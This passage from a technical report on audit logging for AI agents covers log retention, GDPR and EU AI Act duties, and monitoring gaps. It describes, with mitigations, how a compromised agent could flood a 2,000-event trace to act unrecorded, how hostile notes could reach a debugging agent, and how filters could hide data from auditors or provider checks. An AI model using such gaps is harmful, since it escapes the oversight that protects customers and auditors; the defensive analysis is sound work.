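OpenTelemetry leaves content out by default because it can be sensitive and large, and because people who monitor a system may have no right to read its users' data. The conventions have moved to a separate repository since that page appeared. TrueFoundry's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Semantic Conventions* says they remain in development and that content capture is still optional. A developer who relies on these defaults will have no record of what the model received.

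The spill stores aren't audit logs either. ToolRegistry keeps a copy only when it truncates a result, and its default limit is 64,000 characters. A 400-character order is below that limit, so the library would keep no copy of the lookup that led to the wrong date.

Twenty-four hours is also too short for most complaints. A customer may not notice a wrong date until the parcel fails to arrive. But if the shop never deletes full copies, they will eventually hold far more data than the application does. The retention period should depend on how long problems usually take to surface. If nearly all complaints reach the shop within three weeks, it could delete full copies after 30 days and keep only those for calls under investigation longer.

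Storage limits can also destroy evidence. When the store is full, ToolRegistry deletes the oldest file, whoever it belongs to. Its documentation warns that one tenant (a customer organisation that shares the system with others) can cause another's results to be deleted by writing enough of its own. About 1,050 results of 64,000 characters would fill the default space. After writing a single result larger than 64 MiB, the library would presumably delete all the others, because it never deletes the file it has just written. Separate quotas for each tenant are planned for a later version.

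If the developer has assigned owners to results in ToolRegistry, a tenant can't open another tenant's result, even with its identifier. By default, though, the library also accepts results with no owner, so a server with several tenants should use the setting that requires an owner.

Apache's trace has a similar weakness. After 2,000 events, it notes that it has stopped recording and drops the rest. An agent under an attacker's influence could print 2,000 lines and then read the orders without being recorded. Turning off the capture of printed output would prevent this attack. Any audit log should have a separate space limit for each user, and the program should raise an alarm when it reaches a limit.

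People who can read the log may see more than the agent did. NHIMG, an industry group concerned with the security of software accounts, advises companies to treat such logs as sensitive systems. It recommends granting access by role, separating raw data from sanitised views, and recording every search, view and export. In the shop, a developer could see the timing and the errors, support staff could see the returned view, and only the privacy officer could open a full observation, after entering a reason.

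These rules should also apply to software. An engineer who asks an agent to find the cause of a wrong reply may give it access to the logs. If the logs contain full observations, the debugging agent receives all the data that the filter kept from the first agent, along with any hostile delivery notes. The debugging agent needs its own narrow capability, such as one that returns the audit record for a single call without opening the link.

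### Legal duties on logs

Under the storage limitation principle of the *General Data Protection Regulation*, a company may keep data that identifies people only as long as its purpose requires. Under the accountability principle, the company must be able to demonstrate that it follows the data protection principles. People also have a right to have their data erased, with exceptions for matters such as legal obligations and legal claims. For some AI systems, European law also sets a minimum period for keeping logs.

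An audit record supports accountability by helping the shop show that the agent received only three values. Accountability is a weak reason to keep the other 17 values, though, because the shop can show the same thing with much less data by keeping the policy version and the list of omissions. Encrypting or fingerprinting the full observation doesn't take it outside the regulation, since the shop can still connect it to a customer.

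MemberIntel attaches each stored result to a user, so one database command deletes all of a user's results. This works when the results are about the user who asked. In the shop, a staff member's lookup contains a customer's data, so deleting results by staff account would not fulfil that customer's erasure request. The audit record therefore needs to list the customers in each observation. If the program encrypts each customer's data with a separate key, the shop can make all copies of that data unreadable by destroying the key and any backups of it.

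The EU's *AI Act* adds duties for high-risk systems, which would probably include an agent that ranks job applicants but not one that reports shipping dates. Article 12 requires these systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. *EU AI Act Article 12 delay* (2026) groups these events into those that concern risks and modifications, those used to monitor the product after its release, and those used to monitor its operation.

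Providers, which develop a system or put it on the market, and deployers, which use it, must both keep the logs. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows that the provider's duty is still in the July 2026 text. Article 19, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws, in particular data protection law, provide otherwise. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, according to Springlex (2024).

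None of these duties applies yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026 (Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, 2026), postponed the rules for high-risk systems, including those on logs. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, gives a new date of 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment. For AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover, the date is 2 August 2028. *Digital Omnibus on AI* gives the delays as 16 and 12 months, respectively.

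The two sets of rules are easier to reconcile if the audit record and the full observation are kept for different lengths of time. The six-month minimum applies to logs of events, and none of the three groups of events expressly includes a copy of everything a tool returned. A recruiter could probably keep the audit records for six months and delete most full observations after 30 days. A regulator might disagree if the withheld data explained a harmful decision, for example if the filter had removed a qualification from an applicant's file.

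The amendment also lets the EU's AI Office override automatic deletion. Under the new Article 75a, published on EUR-Lex, the Office can order a company to retain all the data and documents needed to assess its compliance. This power mainly covers systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and AI in very large online platforms and search engines. The shop builds on another company's model, so it is unlikely to receive such an order, but a company that sells an agent based on its own model could. That company would need a way to suspend deletion for particular records, which a fixed 24-hour expiry doesn't offer.

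### Should the program record everything?

The best argument for recording everything is that nobody knows in advance what an investigation will need. A list of omissions can explain a missing date, but it can't show whether the text the filter removed was a customer's request for urgent delivery or a hostile instruction. Full observations also let a developer test a new policy on past calls before using it. They are also needed to check whether a filter treats people equally. Yu and colleagues warn that MINIM could give uneven protection because of bias in its training data or scoring guide. If it recognised some kinds of names better than others, a log of field names and reasons would probably not reveal the difference.

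The argument against full recording is that it can undo most of what minimisation achieved. The model's provider no longer receives the 17 extra values, but a log holds them for months, and anyone who breaks into it gets them all. The original data also usually remains in the data store, so the logged copy adds evidence only when the data has changed or the shop has deleted it. No published study reports how often investigators of agent failures needed the full observation, or how often such logs leaked.

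For a capability like order status, it is probably enough to keep the audit record, a keyed fingerprint, and encrypted full copies of a small sample of calls. Encrypted full copies of every call make more sense where leaving data out could hurt someone, such as when a capability supplies an applicant's file to a recruitment agent. Those copies should expire after a short period, which the company can extend.

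Minimisation can also be misused to hide information from oversight, which Yu and colleagues mention without explaining how it might happen. Suppose the shop uses an agent to check whether its staff handle refunds fairly. A manager, citing privacy, changes the policy so that the agent no longer receives customers' complaints. The agent then finds no unfair refusals, and nothing looks wrong in the log of returned views, which is accurate and complete.

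A user could get around the model provider's checks in much the same way, with a filter on their own device. If the filter masks the names in a stolen customer list, the provider may not be able to tell that the list is stolen. The provider's server logs won't help, because the names never reached the servers.

The audit record makes this kind of concealment easier to detect. If it includes the policy version, and the shop keeps a history of who changed each policy and why, an auditor can see that the complaints disappeared from the view on a particular day. The list of omissions shows that the complaints existed. Neither record includes the text of the complaints, so the auditor also needs some full observations, and the shop shouldn't choose which ones. The shop could encrypt every observation with the auditor's public key, keep the copies for 30 days and let the auditor pick a random sample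 to open. If the shop also sent the auditor a fingerprint of each observation at the time of the call, the auditor could detect any copy that the shop later changed or lost.

This still relies on the program that makes the copies. If the manager can change the capability's database query so it never fetches the complaints, the full observation won't contain them either, and its fingerprint will still match. An auditor can catch this only by comparing some observations with the database.
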